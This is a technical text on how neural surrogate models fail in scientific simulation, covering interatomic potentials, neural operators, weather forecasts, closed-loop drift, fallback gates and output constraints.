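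Suppose the force on an atom is wrong by 10 meV/Å, the typical error of a good general-purpose surrogate, and the error always points along the atom's path around a circle of radius 1 Å. The atom then gains 2π × 10 ≈ 63 meV on every lap, more than twice the thermal energy kT at room temperature (26 meV). This is the worst case, since real force errors point in many directions and partly cancel. A tester can detect the inconsistency between forces and energy by moving one atom slightly and comparing the change in predicted energy with the predicted force times the distance. Computing the forces from the predicted energy removes the inconsistency.

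### Slopes from kinks and fitted noise

A ReLU network can satisfy a specification for its values and still give poor slopes. One such network joins the eleven samples of the conversion curve with straight segments. Its output stays between 0 and 1, never falls and is always within 0.025 of the reference. But its slope is 3.93 just before x = 0.1 and 2.39 just after, while the true slope at that point is 3.03. An engineer who reads the slope as a reaction rate will see sudden changes that do not occur in the reactor. A plot of the derivative clearly shows the fault as a series of flat steps.

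Noise in the training data causes larger errors in a surrogate's slopes than in its values. If two neighbouring samples have independent errors of size σ and lie a distance h apart, a surrogate that fits both exactly has a typical slope error of √2·σ/h between them. With σ = 0.001 and h = 0.01, the slope error is 0.14, about four times the true slope at the end of the conversion curve. The surrogate would decrease between roughly 40% of neighbouring pairs of samples there. Placing the samples closer together increases the slope error unless the builder stops the network from fitting the noise.

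A test error may reveal little about the shape of a fit. In *Regularised Atomic Body-Ordered Permutation-Invariant Polynomials for the Construction of Interatomic Potentials*, van der Oord, Csányi and colleagues (2019) fitted polynomials, not neural networks, to the energies and forces of 9,693 arrangements of tungsten atoms. They wrote the energy as a sum of terms for pairs, triples and larger groups of atoms. When they trained on at least 60% of the arrangements, the training and test errors were similar, which usually indicates that a fit generalises. But the pair term oscillated as the distance between two atoms grew, and its minimum was far from the real distance between neighbours. The data determine only the sum of the terms, so errors in different terms can cancel on every arrangement like those in the dataset. Van der Oord and colleagues found the fault by plotting the pair term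 alone, and then judged their potentials on physical properties instead of relying on the test error.

### Neural operators on a finer grid

A neural operator maps one function to another, for example the permeability of the ground to the pressure of the water in it. The most common type, the Fourier neural operator, splits its input into waves, multiplies the low-frequency ones by learned weights and adds the waves up again. Because the weights apply to waves rather than grid points, the same network can run on any grid. People can therefore train it on coarse simulations, which take less computation, and use it to produce output on a fine grid, which researchers call zero-shot super-resolution. *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* (2025) presents this as a practical advantage and notes that, for sufficiently regular functions, the error from using a grid vanishes as the resolution increases.

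A grid with r points per unit length can resolve waves of up to r/2 cycles per unit length. At the grid points, a wave of higher frequency looks like one of lower frequency, an effect called aliasing. On 16 points, for example, a wave with 13 cycles looks like one with three. The sine in the conversion curve has five cycles over ten sampling intervals, which is exactly at the limit.

In *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*, Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025) tested Fourier neural operators on three standard problems: flow through porous material (Darcy flow), the Burgers equation and the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In one experiment, they filtered the Darcy data so that no wave had more than eight cycles, trained the network on 16 points per side and tested it on up to 128. The finer grids contained no new physical detail, but the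 network still produced spurious waves with more than eight cycles. In another, they kept the grid at 128 points and added higher-frequency waves to the test data. The error in those waves rose sharply because the network had not been trained on them.

Moving to a finer grid ordinarily changes both the sampling rate and the range of frequencies in the data. A network trained on unfiltered Darcy data at 16 points produced visible stripes at 128 points, which are the symptom to look for. Sakarvadia and colleagues report that losses varied across the test grids by factors of 1 for Darcy flow, 2 for Burgers and 10 for Navier–Stokes. Adding the physical equations to the loss did not help, and giving that term more weight increased the test error. Networks limited to the frequencies in their training data avoided the stripes but could not predict higher frequencies. Training on a mixture of grids,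 with only a few computationally demanding fine-grid simulations, worked much better, although the method is then no longer zero-shot.

These experiments leave open whether a better network could succeed. Subedi and Tewari (2026), in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, prove that without further assumptions none can. They consider a class of very simple linear operators and a test grid m times as fine as the training grid. One example is enough to learn any of these operators perfectly on the training grid. But for every learning method, the class contains an operator for which the expected squared error on the finer grid is at least

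(a²/4)(1 − 1/m)

where a is a lower limit on the size of the input function, whose values never exceed 1 in size. The factor 1 − 1/m is the share of test points that are missing from the training grid. The rest of the formula is what one would expect if the output at each missing point could equally well take either of two values a distance a apart: the best guess is halfway, with an error of a/2. With a = 1 and a grid twice as fine, the bound is 0.125, and more training examples do not lower it.

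The proof works because the outputs may vary without limit between grid points. If the outputs of both the reference and the surrogate satisfy

|w(y₁) − w(y₂)| ≤ c·|y₁ − y₂|^α

for fixed c and an exponent α between 0 and 1, the error on a fine grid is limited in the same way as under the Lipschitz condition, which is the case α = 1: by the coarse-grid error plus a term for the distance between the grids. Subedi and Tewari show that solutions of many diffusion-type equations satisfy it and that common neural operators give continuous output under mild conditions. The optimistic and pessimistic results are therefore compatible. Smoothness guarantees that the error shrinks as the training grid becomes finer, but a training grid of 16 points can still be much too coarse.

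### Holes in learned interatomic potentials

Learned interatomic potentials are the best-documented case of failure between samples. They usually approximate density functional theory (DFT). Researchers picture the energy over all possible arrangements of atoms as a landscape. Stable structures lie at its minima, and the easiest route between two minima crosses a saddle point, or transition state. The landscape has three dimensions for every atom, so the training data cover very little of it.

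*Optimal Autonomous MLIP Dataset Building* (Fletcher, Bartók and Pártay, 2025) describes "holes", regions where a potential assigns impossibly low energies, typically to structures whose atoms almost overlap. Real atoms repel each other strongly at such distances. The training data rarely include these structures, because their true energies are very high and the DFT calculation often fails, so the potential has to extrapolate. Parackal and colleagues mapped the energy of a tungsten nitride as its tungsten atoms moved and saw unphysical drops at short distances in the potentials SevenNet-0 and CHGNet. They note that such drops are common in potentials without a built-in repulsion term.

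A hole can ruin a simulation even if it fills only a tiny part of the energy landscape. Programs that relax a structure move its atoms downhill in energy, so the atoms can end up in a hole. Simulations at a fixed temperature visit an arrangement of energy E in proportion to exp(−E/kT). At room temperature, an energy that is 1 eV too low multiplies this weight by about 6 × 10¹⁶, so a hole can dominate the results. Energy barriers may keep a short simulation out of it, which is why ordinary tests near stable structures often miss holes.

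Fletcher and colleagues ran into this problem when they used nested sampling to build a dataset for magnesium. This method keeps a set of arrangements, removes the one with the highest enthalpy (energy plus a pressure term), replaces it with a randomly altered copy of another, and repeats. Once a few copies reach a hole, they outlast all the others and fill the set. To prevent this, they used a committee, which is a group of fitted models, and rejected any move to an arrangement where the models' predictions had a standard deviation above 62.5 meV per atom. The predictions differed far more in the holes than anywhere else, so disagreement was a reliable warning in this case.

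### False minima

Even without overlapping atoms, a small error can make a surrogate predict stable structures that do not exist. For example, the reference energy x⁴ + 0.01x² has one minimum on the interval from −1 to 1, at zero. A surrogate that returns x⁴ − 0.01x² is never off by more than 0.02 on this interval, where the reference energy rises to 1.01. But the surrogate has a local maximum at zero and two false minima at about x = ±0.07.

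In *Global properties of the energy landscape* (2025), Cărare, Thiemann and colleagues searched for such errors in six small molecules, including aspirin and paracetamol. They first used DFT to find 28 minima and 67 transition states, which took more than 100,000 processor hours. They then explored the landscapes of seven learned potentials, with 20 searches for each molecule. Between relaxations, the searches only rotated parts of the molecule around its bonds, so the bonds should have stayed the same. They counted a structure as unphysical if its bonds had changed or if a hydrogen atom had more than one bond.

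Every learned potential had unphysical minima. The same kind of search found none in GFN2-xTB, a simplified quantum-mechanical method that does not use machine learning, so the search does not explain the unphysical minima. All the learned potentials also missed more than half of the true transition states.

For three of the potentials, Allegro, MACE and NequIP, each molecule needed its own model. Cărare and colleagues first trained these models on structures from simulated molecular motion, then trained second versions with structures along the paths between minima added. The table gives the mean absolute energy error of MACE in meV.

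| Molecule | Motion data only: error on motion | Motion data only: error on paths | With path data: error on paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | 2.2 | 492.3 | 14.6 |
| Azobenzene | 0.6 | 412.7 | 1.9 |
| Paracetamol | 1.2 | 271.3 | 1.1 |
| Salicylic acid | 0.7 | 127.4 | 2.1 |
| Malonaldehyde | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Ethanol | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For the four larger molecules, errors were hundreds of times larger on the paths than on simulated motion, so a test on simulated motion alone did not reveal them. The simulations had stayed near a few minima and seldom crossed the barriers between them. For malonaldehyde and ethanol, which have only two minima each, the error on the paths was small from the start.

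The second versions of the potentials, trained with the path data, had lower test errors and matched more of the true minima. On one pathway in salicylic acid, they also improved the predicted transition time at low temperature by factors of 10⁴ (Allegro) and 10⁶ (MACE). But they produced more unphysical minima than the first versions, a problem that the test errors did not reveal. Cărare and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign of a rougher energy landscape.

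### When several models share an error

A second model can expose a false minimum in the first, but only if the two make different errors. Parackal and colleagues found that MACE-MPA-0, a version of MACE, had a minimum for AlTiN₃ that neither DFT nor the other versions of MACE had, and that relaxations became trapped there. They recommend searching for new structures using models with different training data, and preferably different architectures.

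*Local topology hallucinations in universal machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Liu, Wang and Shen, 2026) compares the sign of the energy's curvature in three released models, MACE, CHGNet and M3GNet, with DFT calculations that used PBE, a standard approximation. The sign determines whether a structure is stable. At a true minimum, the energy curves upwards in every direction. If it curves downwards in some direction, the structure is unstable and will move away along that direction.

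When two of the three models predicted upward curvature and the third disagreed, the majority was right in 55 of 57 cases. When the majority predicted downward curvature, it was right in only 5 of 56. Unanimous predictions were little better, with 15 of 15 correct for upward curvature but only 5 of 14 for downward.

These figures depend on how Liu, Wang and Shen chose the directions. They took them from the two lowest-curvature directions of each model, where a model that underestimates the curvature is most likely to get the sign wrong. In their first sample, the true curvature was positive in 41 of 42 directions, so almost no negative prediction could be correct. The success rate of 5 in 56 therefore does not apply to random directions, but it is relevant to structure searches, because a program looking for instabilities follows the same low-curvature directions.

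Downward curvature matters most when the model also has a minimum further along that direction. In the compound LiGe₂S, all three models had two separate minima, and MACE had a complete transition path between its two, with a barrier of about 12 meV per atom. When Liu, Wang and Shen relaxed these structures with DFT, both minima of each model led to the same structure. They repeated this test on ten selected minima from several compounds, and nine returned to the structure where the search had started. The tenth fell slightly outside their distance criterion for a match, but had the same crystal structure as the starting point and an energy within 1 meV per atom of it. In a control compound, NaSi₄, DFT kept two distinct minima, so the procedure does not always merge separate minima.

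The three models also erred in similar directions, which is why comparing them gave so little protection. Scale alone did not explain the errors. In MgSN₂, after one overall rescaling, the curvatures of all three models differed from the reference by about 4%, but each model still predicted a downward curvature at a true minimum.

This result is consistent with the experience with magnesium. In a hole, the atomic arrangements are unlike anything in the training data, and the members of a committee tend to extrapolate differently. The false instabilities occur close to ordinary crystal structures, where different models can make the same mistake. Disagreement between models is therefore a good reason to run the reference, but it isn't safe to skip the reference just because they agree.

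The study covers selected crystals of two or three elements, with the size and shape of the repeating cell held fixed, so it does not establish how often false minima occur across chemistry. Not all models share the fault. Liu, Wang and Shen tested a fourth model, SevenNet-Omni, on three of the false instabilities. It avoided all three and still found the genuine instability in NaSi₄. Three larger crystals had false instabilities but no additional stable minima.

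A suspicious instability is cheap to check. The tester moves the atoms by a small distance h, 0.01 Å in this study, forwards and backwards along the predicted direction u and computes the reference forces F₊ and F₋ at the two positions. The curvature is then approximately

k = −(F₊ − F₋)·u / (2h)

Liu, Wang and Shen applied this test to 18 new structures, one direction in each. Nine of the twelve predicted instabilities were false, and all six predictions of stability were correct. The tests took 36 displaced DFT calculations, compared with the 780 needed to compute the curvature in every direction. However, the test only covers small movements. In one case, the curvature was upward as the test required, but a larger displacement in the same direction led to a different DFT minimum, 21 meV per atom higher. Liu, Wang and Shen therefore recommend also relaxing the displaced structure with DFT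 before discarding it.

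## Use outside the sampled region and in repeated steps

The samples of the conversion curve stop at x = 1, but a network returns a number for any input, including x = 2. Users sometimes leave the sampled region on purpose, for example to forecast a heatwave hotter than any on record. Others leave it unintentionally when they run the surrogate in a closed loop or use it in an optimiser.

### A straight line beyond the data

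Start at an input x₀ and move away in a fixed direction v, so that the input is x₀ + tv with t increasing. A ReLU unit in the first layer receives a sum that is linear in t, so it switches on or off at most once. Units in later layers can switch more often, but the whole network has only finitely many straight pieces, so the switching eventually ends. Beyond the last switch, the output is

g(x₀ + tv) = a + bt

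with a and b fixed. The slope b depends on the weights of the units that remain on, and there are no samples out there to correct it.

A bounded quantity can therefore stay within its limits in that direction only if b is exactly zero. The ReLU network that joins the eleven samples of the conversion curve with straight segments is admissible on [0, 1]. If it has no further kinks, it continues beyond x = 1 at the slope of its last segment, 0.044. Its output exceeds 1 after x = 1.15 and reaches 1.39 at x = 10, when the real reaction has long been finished.

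Surrogates can break periodic laws in the same way. The energy of a molecule repeats when one part of it turns through 360° around a bond, but a straight-line extrapolation repeats only if it is flat. A network trained on angles between 0° and 360° will generally give a different energy at 3,600°, although the atoms are back where they started. Builders can avoid this by giving the network the sine and cosine of the angle instead, which never leave the sampled range.

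In a network with tanh units, each tanh levels off far from the data, so the output approaches a constant along each direction. That constant may still lie outside the allowed range.

### Why the convex hull is a poor test

A common rule of thumb is to trust a surrogate inside the convex hull of its samples. The hull is the set of all weighted averages of the samples, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. In a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

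With many inputs, the hull takes up almost none of the space. Suppose n samples lie in a ball of radius 1 around the origin, in d dimensions. For each sample p, draw the smaller ball whose diameter runs from the origin to p. Every point q of the hull lies in at least one of these small balls. If q lay outside them all, then q·p < q·q would hold for every sample p. It would also hold for every weighted average of the samples, including q itself, which is impossible. Each small ball has at most half the radius of the large one, and so at most 1/2^d of its volume. Hence

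share of the ball inside the hull ≤ n/2^d

With 30 inputs, 10,000 samples enclose less than 0.001% of the ball's volume. With 150 inputs, as in the starting states of the atmospheric chemistry surrogate, they enclose at most a fraction of 7 × 10⁻⁴².

Real inputs are correlated and seldom fill a ball, so the hull works better in practice than this limit suggests. Even so, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by Balestriero and colleagues that new points in many dimensions very probably lie outside the hull. If nearly every input lies outside, a warning about such inputs does not help the user, and Wade and Teferra found that points outside the hull need not have large errors. Inputs inside the hull can also give inadmissible output, since every violation on the conversion curve lies within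 the hull of its eleven samples.

Zhang and colleagues use a simpler test, checking whether any variable lies outside its range in the training data. This takes two comparisons per variable. If any variable is out of range, the point is certainly outside the hull, but a point with every variable in range may still lie in a large gap.

### Record-breaking weather

In weather data, a value outside the training range is a record high or low. Zhang and colleagues defined records against the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind for each land grid cell and calendar month between 1979 and 2017, the period that supplied most of the training data. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, and used these cases to compare the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre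 for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

Across all cases, the AI models had lower errors than HRES at most lead times, except Pangu-Weather for temperature. On record-breaking cases alone, HRES was more accurate for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The pattern was the same for 2018 and in a comparison with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather set up for operational use.

The AI forecasts were too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records. This bias grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if each forecast had a soft cap near the old extreme. HRES had a much smaller bias. The AI models also forecast too few records and tended to err on the same events.

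Part of this result may come from averaging. Each AI model in the comparison returns a single forecast, and training to minimise average error pulls that forecast away from extremes and towards the middle of the possible outcomes. HRES is a single physical simulation, which does not average. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that such a comparison is unfair. They tested two AI models that produce an ensemble, meaning a set of possible forecasts, against the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. For record heat over land in 2022, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every member's forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for the AI model WeatherNext2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen.

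The ranking depended on which dataset was treated as the truth. One standard dataset contained 622,799 record cases for 2022 and another contained 795,818, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both. The AI models were clearly ahead on the second dataset and had mixed results on the first. They were also ahead when tested against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. Wessel and colleagues studied only heat in a single year and do not rule out that AI models extrapolate poorly.

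Averaging should matter least in short forecasts, where the possible outcomes are still close together. Zhang and colleagues found the widest gap in these forecasts, so averaging probably does not fully explain it. The records required only fairly mild extrapolation, because a temperature that is new for one place and month may be common elsewhere. GraphCast predicted the unprecedented rainfall in Dubai in 2024 well, perhaps because the rain resembled past extremes in other regions. Builders can check any surrogate for the same fault by plotting the signed error against the distance beyond the training range.

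### How an optimiser selects errors

Engineers often use a surrogate to search for the best design. The optimiser tries many inputs and keeps the one with the highest predicted score, which is the true score plus the surrogate's error. The surrogate therefore tends to overestimate the chosen design's score, even if its errors average zero.

Suppose 1,000 designs are equally good, and the surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. The largest of the 1,000 errors is on average 3.2 standard deviations, so the design the surrogate ranks best looks about 0.032 better than it is. With a million designs, the average is 4.9 standard deviations, or 0.049.

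The effect is weaker when the designs differ in quality. If the true values are also normally distributed, with variance s², and the errors have variance σ², a design that scores z above the average has an expected error of

z · σ²/(s² + σ²)

When the true values vary three times as much as the errors, a tenth of a design's apparent advantage is error, and this share rises to half when the two vary equally. The share usually grows during a search, because the designs that remain near the end are all good and differ little. A surrogate with an excellent R² over the whole region can therefore be almost useless for choosing among those last designs.

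On the conversion curve, the search for the highest conversion ends at x = 0.854, where the true value is 0.986, and misses the higher true value of 0.993 at x = 1. If the search can also leave the sampled region, the score may keep improving along the ReLU network's straight-line extrapolation, in which case the optimiser stops only at a preset limit. Running the reference once on the winning design shows whether the predicted gain is false, but does not find the true optimum.

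### Bias and random error over 1,000 steps

In a closed loop, the size of each error matters less than whether the errors have the same sign. Suppose the true value stays constant. One surrogate adds an error of 0.0001 at every step, and another adds independent random errors with mean zero and standard deviation 0.001. After N steps, the first is off by 0.0001·N and the second typically by 0.001·√N, so the first is usually further off once N exceeds 100.

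| Steps | Constant bias of 0.0001 | Random error of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.1 |

In single-step tests, the biased surrogate's error is ten times smaller than that of the surrogate with random errors, but after 1,000 steps it is three times larger. If one surrogate had both kinds of error, its single-step RMSE would be 0.001005, and the bias would be hard to notice in that figure. The mean of the signed errors does reveal the bias, because over 10,000 independent test inputs the random errors shift this mean by only about 0.00001, a tenth of the bias.

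The example assumes that an error has no influence on later steps. In most simulations it does. If each step multiplies the existing error by λ and adds a bias b, then

eₖ₊₁ = λeₖ + b

Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by λ and adds a new error b. With b = 0.0001 and λ = 0.99, the error levels off at b/(1 − λ) = 0.01. With λ = 1.01, it reaches about 210 after 1,000 steps. In the atmosphere, small errors double every two or three days. Duraisamy gives this as one reason why neural surrogates suit forecasts of up to ten days, because these end after three to five doublings. Simulations that need tens of thousands of steps have no such limit on error growth.

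### A surrogate inside a collapsing star

Thümmler and Kuroda (2026), in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, ran an unusually thorough closed-loop test of a surrogate. Their program simulates the collapse of a massive star, including the neutrinos that carry energy through it. At every time step, a solver computes the exchange between neutrinos and matter in each grid cell from a set of equations. They trained the surrogate on 2.74 million recorded calls to this solver, which also served as the reference.

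On held-out calls, R² was 0.982 for the electron fraction (the number of electrons per proton or neutron) and between 0.87 and 0.94 for the changes in radiation, energy and momentum. Thümmler and Kuroda consider these figures optimistic because the held-out calls came from the same simulation as the training calls. On a separate, higher-resolution simulation, R² stayed at 0.90 or above for the electron fraction but fell to between 0.06 and 0.32 for the energy change.

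The first surrogate crashed the simulation within two steps. In 59% of the recorded updates, the energy of the matter did not change at all, and the typical change was about 5,500 times smaller than the network's error. The network therefore introduced small false changes everywhere. The program amplified them when it recovered the density from the energy, and the density fell by a factor of a hundred. Thümmler and Kuroda fixed this by having the network predict the electron fraction and the entropy, then computing the energy from those two with the program's own equation of state. The simulation then survived for 102 steps, but it needs 53,203 to reach the point where the star's core rebounds.

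A slow drift remained, caused by biased errors. It carried the simulation into states that were, on average, 73 times as far from the nearest training states as those were from one another. Entropy reached 62, although it never exceeded 7.8 in the real data. Adding more real data did not help, because no real simulation visits such states. Adding states from the surrogate's own runs, labelled by the reference, raised survival to 557 steps. When Thümmler and Kuroda also penalised strong responses to the fed-back inputs, which amounts to lowering λ, five newly trained networks survived for a median of 1,086 steps. After the rebound, however, adding states from the surrogate's own runs cut average survival from 64 steps to 6.

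Test error did not predict how many steps a network would last in the simulation. Thümmler and Kuroda scored fourteen networks on a common set of held-out calls and counted the steps each one lasted. Less accurate networks tended to last longer (rank correlation +0.73), but this reflected a difference between two families of networks. Those trained on a few cells had larger errors on the common set and lasted longer than those trained on cells from the whole star. After controlling for family, the correlation was −0.04. Within the families it was +0.60 and −0.31, and neither was statistically significant.

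With so few networks in each family, a moderate relationship could have gone unnoticed, but a builder could not have used the test error to choose among them. Janssen, Branca and Buck (2026), in *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry*, report a similar conflict for the chemistry of interstellar gas. Fully connected networks were the most accurate, but their errors grew over long runs. Models that compress the chemical state and evolve the compressed version were less accurate but accumulated less error when applied repeatedly.

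The number of steps a surrogate runs before crashing is an unreliable basis for comparison. Thümmler and Kuroda ran one network, with identical weights, through two implementations whose outputs differed by less than 10⁻¹⁵ per call. One run passed 2,000 steps and the other crashed at step 293. A fair comparison requires several trained copies of each surrogate, all run with the same code.

### Returning doubtful inputs to the reference

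The usual guard against these problems is a fallback gate, which sends doubtful inputs to the reference and the rest to the surrogate. Some gates measure how much the predictions of a committee of networks differ. The main gate in the star simulation measured how far an input lay from the centre of the training data, allowing for the spread and correlation of the variables.

This gate prevented crashes but not drift. In one test, it sent 99.88% of the cell updates to the reference, so the network handled only about one in 830. The simulation ran for 6,000 steps without crashing, yet its central density ended 19.9% below that of a run without the surrogate. The error grew little for about the first 600 steps, then grew linearly, as it would under a constant bias. The gate was very good at detecting steps with large errors, but much worse at detecting the small errors that accumulate.

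A gate also has to save time. Let R be the cost of a reference call, S the cost of a surrogate call and G the cost of the check, and let d be the share of inputs that the gate defers to the reference. If every input passes through both the surrogate and the gate, the average cost per input is S + G + dR. This is less than R only if

d < 1 − (S + G)/R

Gates based on disagreement between networks work this way, because they need the outputs first. A gate that looks only at the input can skip the surrogate for deferred inputs. The average cost is then G + dR + (1 − d)S, and the condition relaxes to

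d < 1 − G/(R − S)

In the star simulation, a surrogate call took 0.17 times as much computation as a reference call. Thümmler and Kuroda measured how much computation the gate took in three versions.

| Version of the gate | G/R | Largest d if every input also runs the surrogate | Largest d if deferred inputs skip it |
|---|---|---|---|
| As deployed | 0.391 | 44% | 53% |
| Faster compiler settings | 0.153 | 68% | 82% |
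| Correlations ignored | 0.016 | 81% | 98% |

The gate deferred between 96.8% and 99.7% of the cells. As deployed, it therefore increased the running time of this part of the program to 136% of the original and made the whole simulation about 4% to 6% slower. The version that ignores correlations would match the original running time if it deferred 98% of the cells. If it deferred 96.8%, it would save about 1% of the solver's running time, too little to notice in the whole run.

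A better surrogate barely changed the share of cells that the gate deferred. Two networks for the outer part of the star ran for medians of 326 and 82 steps before failing, but the gate deferred 98.1% and 99.7% of their cells, respectively. These deferrals were correct, because the loop had left the region covered by the training data in both cases. A gate based on disagreement between networks separated good states from bad ones more accurately but still deferred 94% of cells.

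Before building a gate, it is also worth measuring how long the check takes inside the real program and what share of the total running time the reference solver takes. When Thümmler and Kuroda timed their gate on its own, it seemed to take 0.031 times as long as a reference call, about a thirteenth of the time it took in use. On the processor that limited the speed of their simulation, the solver took 16.9% of the time after the rebound, so even a perfect surrogate that took no time to run could have made the simulation only 1/(1 − 0.169) ≈ 1.2 times faster.

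All the runs in this study used one program and one type of computer node, and the closed-loop tests covered a single model star, so the deferral rates may be much lower elsewhere. The break-even conditions are simple arithmetic, so they apply to any surrogate.

### Uses that pass

A gate saves time most easily when the reference solver is very slow and the surrogate's inputs don't come from its own output. *Continually learning neural-operator surrogate for three-dimensional airborne electromagnetic Bayesian inversion* (Chung, Lockwood and Caers, 2026) describes such a case. An aircraft sends magnetic pulses into the ground and records the response at more than two million points, and geologists work out which arrangements of conductive rock could have produced each recording. This requires about 10¹⁰ simulations, each taking the solver tens of seconds. Chung and colleagues estimate that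 they would take the solver 26,300 years and the surrogate seconds. The surrogate and the gate take negligible time compared with the solver, so the gate would save time at almost any deferral rate.

Breaking even is a weak requirement here. If the gate sent 1% of the recordings to the solver, solving those would take about 263 years. When the surrogate's running time is negligible, the speedup is close to 1/d, where d is the fraction of inputs deferred to the solver. A project that needs to run 10,000 times faster can therefore defer at most one input in 10,000.

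This use has a mild form of the optimiser's problem, because the search favours rock models whose surrogate output fits the recording. Chung and colleagues checked for this by running the same search with the full solver, and the results agreed. Design searches can pass in a similar way if their final candidates are checked against the reference. For a single important answer, a certificate that bounds its error can replace the gate.

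Some closed loops also work without a gate. In *Towards Spatio-Temporal Extrapolation of Phase-Field Simulations with Convolution-Only Neural Networks*, Bonneville, Bieberdorf and colleagues (2026) simulated liquid copper corroding a tantalum-titanium alloy. They trained the surrogate on small pieces of metal and short times, then ran it on larger pieces for longer. Errors in the main quantities and spatial statistics were typically below 5% within the training conditions and below 15% far beyond them. The network applies the same local rule everywhere, and most patches of a large piece resemble those it was trained on. A separate correction restores the original composition wherever the corrosion has not yet arrived, which prevents a bias from building up there.

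Thümmler and Kuroda tried a comparable correction early in the collapse, when the exchange between neutrinos and matter is negligible. They forced the surrogate to leave the state unchanged, and the central density then matched the true value to six figures for 12,000 steps. The correction saved no time because it switched the surrogate off where it would have been used.

The builder can exactly remove any part of the bias that violates a known conservation law. Huang and Greenberg (2025), in *Geometric and Physical Constraints Synergistically Enhance Neural PDE Surrogates*, trained surrogates for waves in a closed basin. After each step, they subtracted the average change in water height to keep the total volume constant. Surrogates with this constraint and built-in symmetries were the most accurate over long runs, including runs longer than those in the training data. In the star simulation,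 by contrast, neither a constant offset nor a conservation law could correct about three quarters of the bias.

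## Bounding and correcting the output

A builder who knows the limits of an output can apply a fixed formula that turns the last layer's unrestricted raw output, z, into a value within those limits. If a property links several outputs, a correction can adjust them together. Both methods are hard constraints and hold even far outside the sampled region. However, each handles one input at a time, so neither can prevent an output from decreasing as an input increases.

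### Formulas for common limits

| Requirement | Formula | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between a and b | a + (b − a)/(1 + exp(−z)), the sigmoid | Strictly between a and b | Never equals a or b, and learns slowly near them |
| Positive | exp(z) | Above zero | An error in z multiplies the output |
| Positive | ln(1 + exp(z)), the softplus | Above zero | Almost flat when z is very negative |
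| Fractions of a whole | exp(zᵢ)/Σ exp(zⱼ), the softmax | All positive, sum equal to one | No fraction can be zero |
| Positive-definite matrix | LLᵀ, where L is triangular with a positive diagonal (the Cholesky factor) | Positive definite | An error in one entry of L spreads to several entries of the matrix |
| At least 0, or between a and b | max(0, z), or min(b, max(a, z)), clipping | Within the limits, which it can reach | No gradient outside the limits |

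A symmetric matrix M is positive definite if vᵀMv is positive for every nonzero vector v. The stiffness matrix of a stable material must have this property, or some deformation would release energy. Suppose the true matrix has 1 and 0.8 on its diagonal and 0.88 off the diagonal. Its determinant is 0.8 − 0.7744 ≈ 0.026. If a network predicts the entries separately and returns 0.90 instead of 0.88, the determinant becomes −0.01, so an error of 0.02 makes the predicted material unstable. If the network instead predicts the Cholesky factor L and the matrix is computed as LLᵀ, then vᵀLLᵀv is the squared length of Lᵀv, which is positive for every nonzero v. The network needs no extra outputs, because L has as many free entries as a symmetric matrix.

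The sigmoid and softmax learn slowly near their limits. For a sigmoid output s between 0 and 1, the slope of s with respect to z is s(1 − s), and the squared error against a target t has the slope

2(s − t) · s(1 − s)

With a target t of 0, the slope of the squared error with respect to the sigmoid's input is 0.25 when the output s is 0.5, but only 0.002 when s is 0.999. The output that is almost completely wrong gets a correction 125 times smaller. The cross-entropy loss, −t ln s − (1 − t) ln(1 − s), avoids this problem because its slope is s − t.

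Neither formula returns exactly zero for any finite z. A sigmoid reaches one in a million only at z = −13.8. Small leftover values can add up. If a softmax gives 0.00001 to each of 990 absent species, together they hold about 1% of the material. One remedy is to stretch the sigmoid's range slightly, say from −0.05 to 1.05, and clip the result to between 0 and 1.

Builders often combine the exponential with training on the logarithm of the output, which suits quantities that span many orders of magnitude. This can introduce a bias, because the squared error is smallest at the mean of the logarithms, and the exponential of that mean is lower than the mean of the outputs. If the same input leads equally often to 1 and to 100, the surrogate returns 10, although the average is 50.5. For normally distributed scatter with standard deviation σ in the natural logarithm, the result is too low by the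 factor exp(−σ²/2), or 12% when σ = 0.5. Multiplying by exp(σ²/2) removes this bias, but only if the scatter is in the reference. If the inputs determine the output and the network makes errors of size σ with mean zero in the logarithm, its average output is already too high by the factor exp(σ²/2), and the correction would raise that factor to exp(σ²).

### A sigmoid on the conversion curve

The conversion must stay between 0 and 1, so a sigmoid is an obvious choice. Suppose the builder retrains with one and the new raw output is

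z(x) = ln(exp(5x) − 1) + 0.4x sin(10πx)

The first term alone would reproduce the reference exactly, because the sigmoid turns it into 1 − exp(−5x). The first term is infinite at x = 0, where the reference is zero, so a real network would return a small positive number there. The second term vanishes at the other ten samples and causes errors of up to about 0.02 between them, as in the original surrogate.

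The output no longer overshoots because it cannot reach 1, but it still falls on three stretches that together make up 16% of the interval. On the last stretch, it drops from 0.990 to 0.987 while the true conversion rises from 0.987 to 0.991. A sigmoid increases with z, so the output falls wherever z falls. To prevent this, the builder has to restrict the network that produces z, for example by making it monotone.

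### One leading quantity and its ratios

Some outputs have to become zero together. In a tokamak, a type of fusion device, turbulence carries heat and particles out of the plasma. This turbulence starts only above a critical temperature gradient, so below it these flows are all zero. Networks that predict the flows separately will place the threshold at slightly different gradients. Between two of these thresholds, the surrogate predicts a physically impossible state, such as turbulent heat flow through the ions but none through the electrons.

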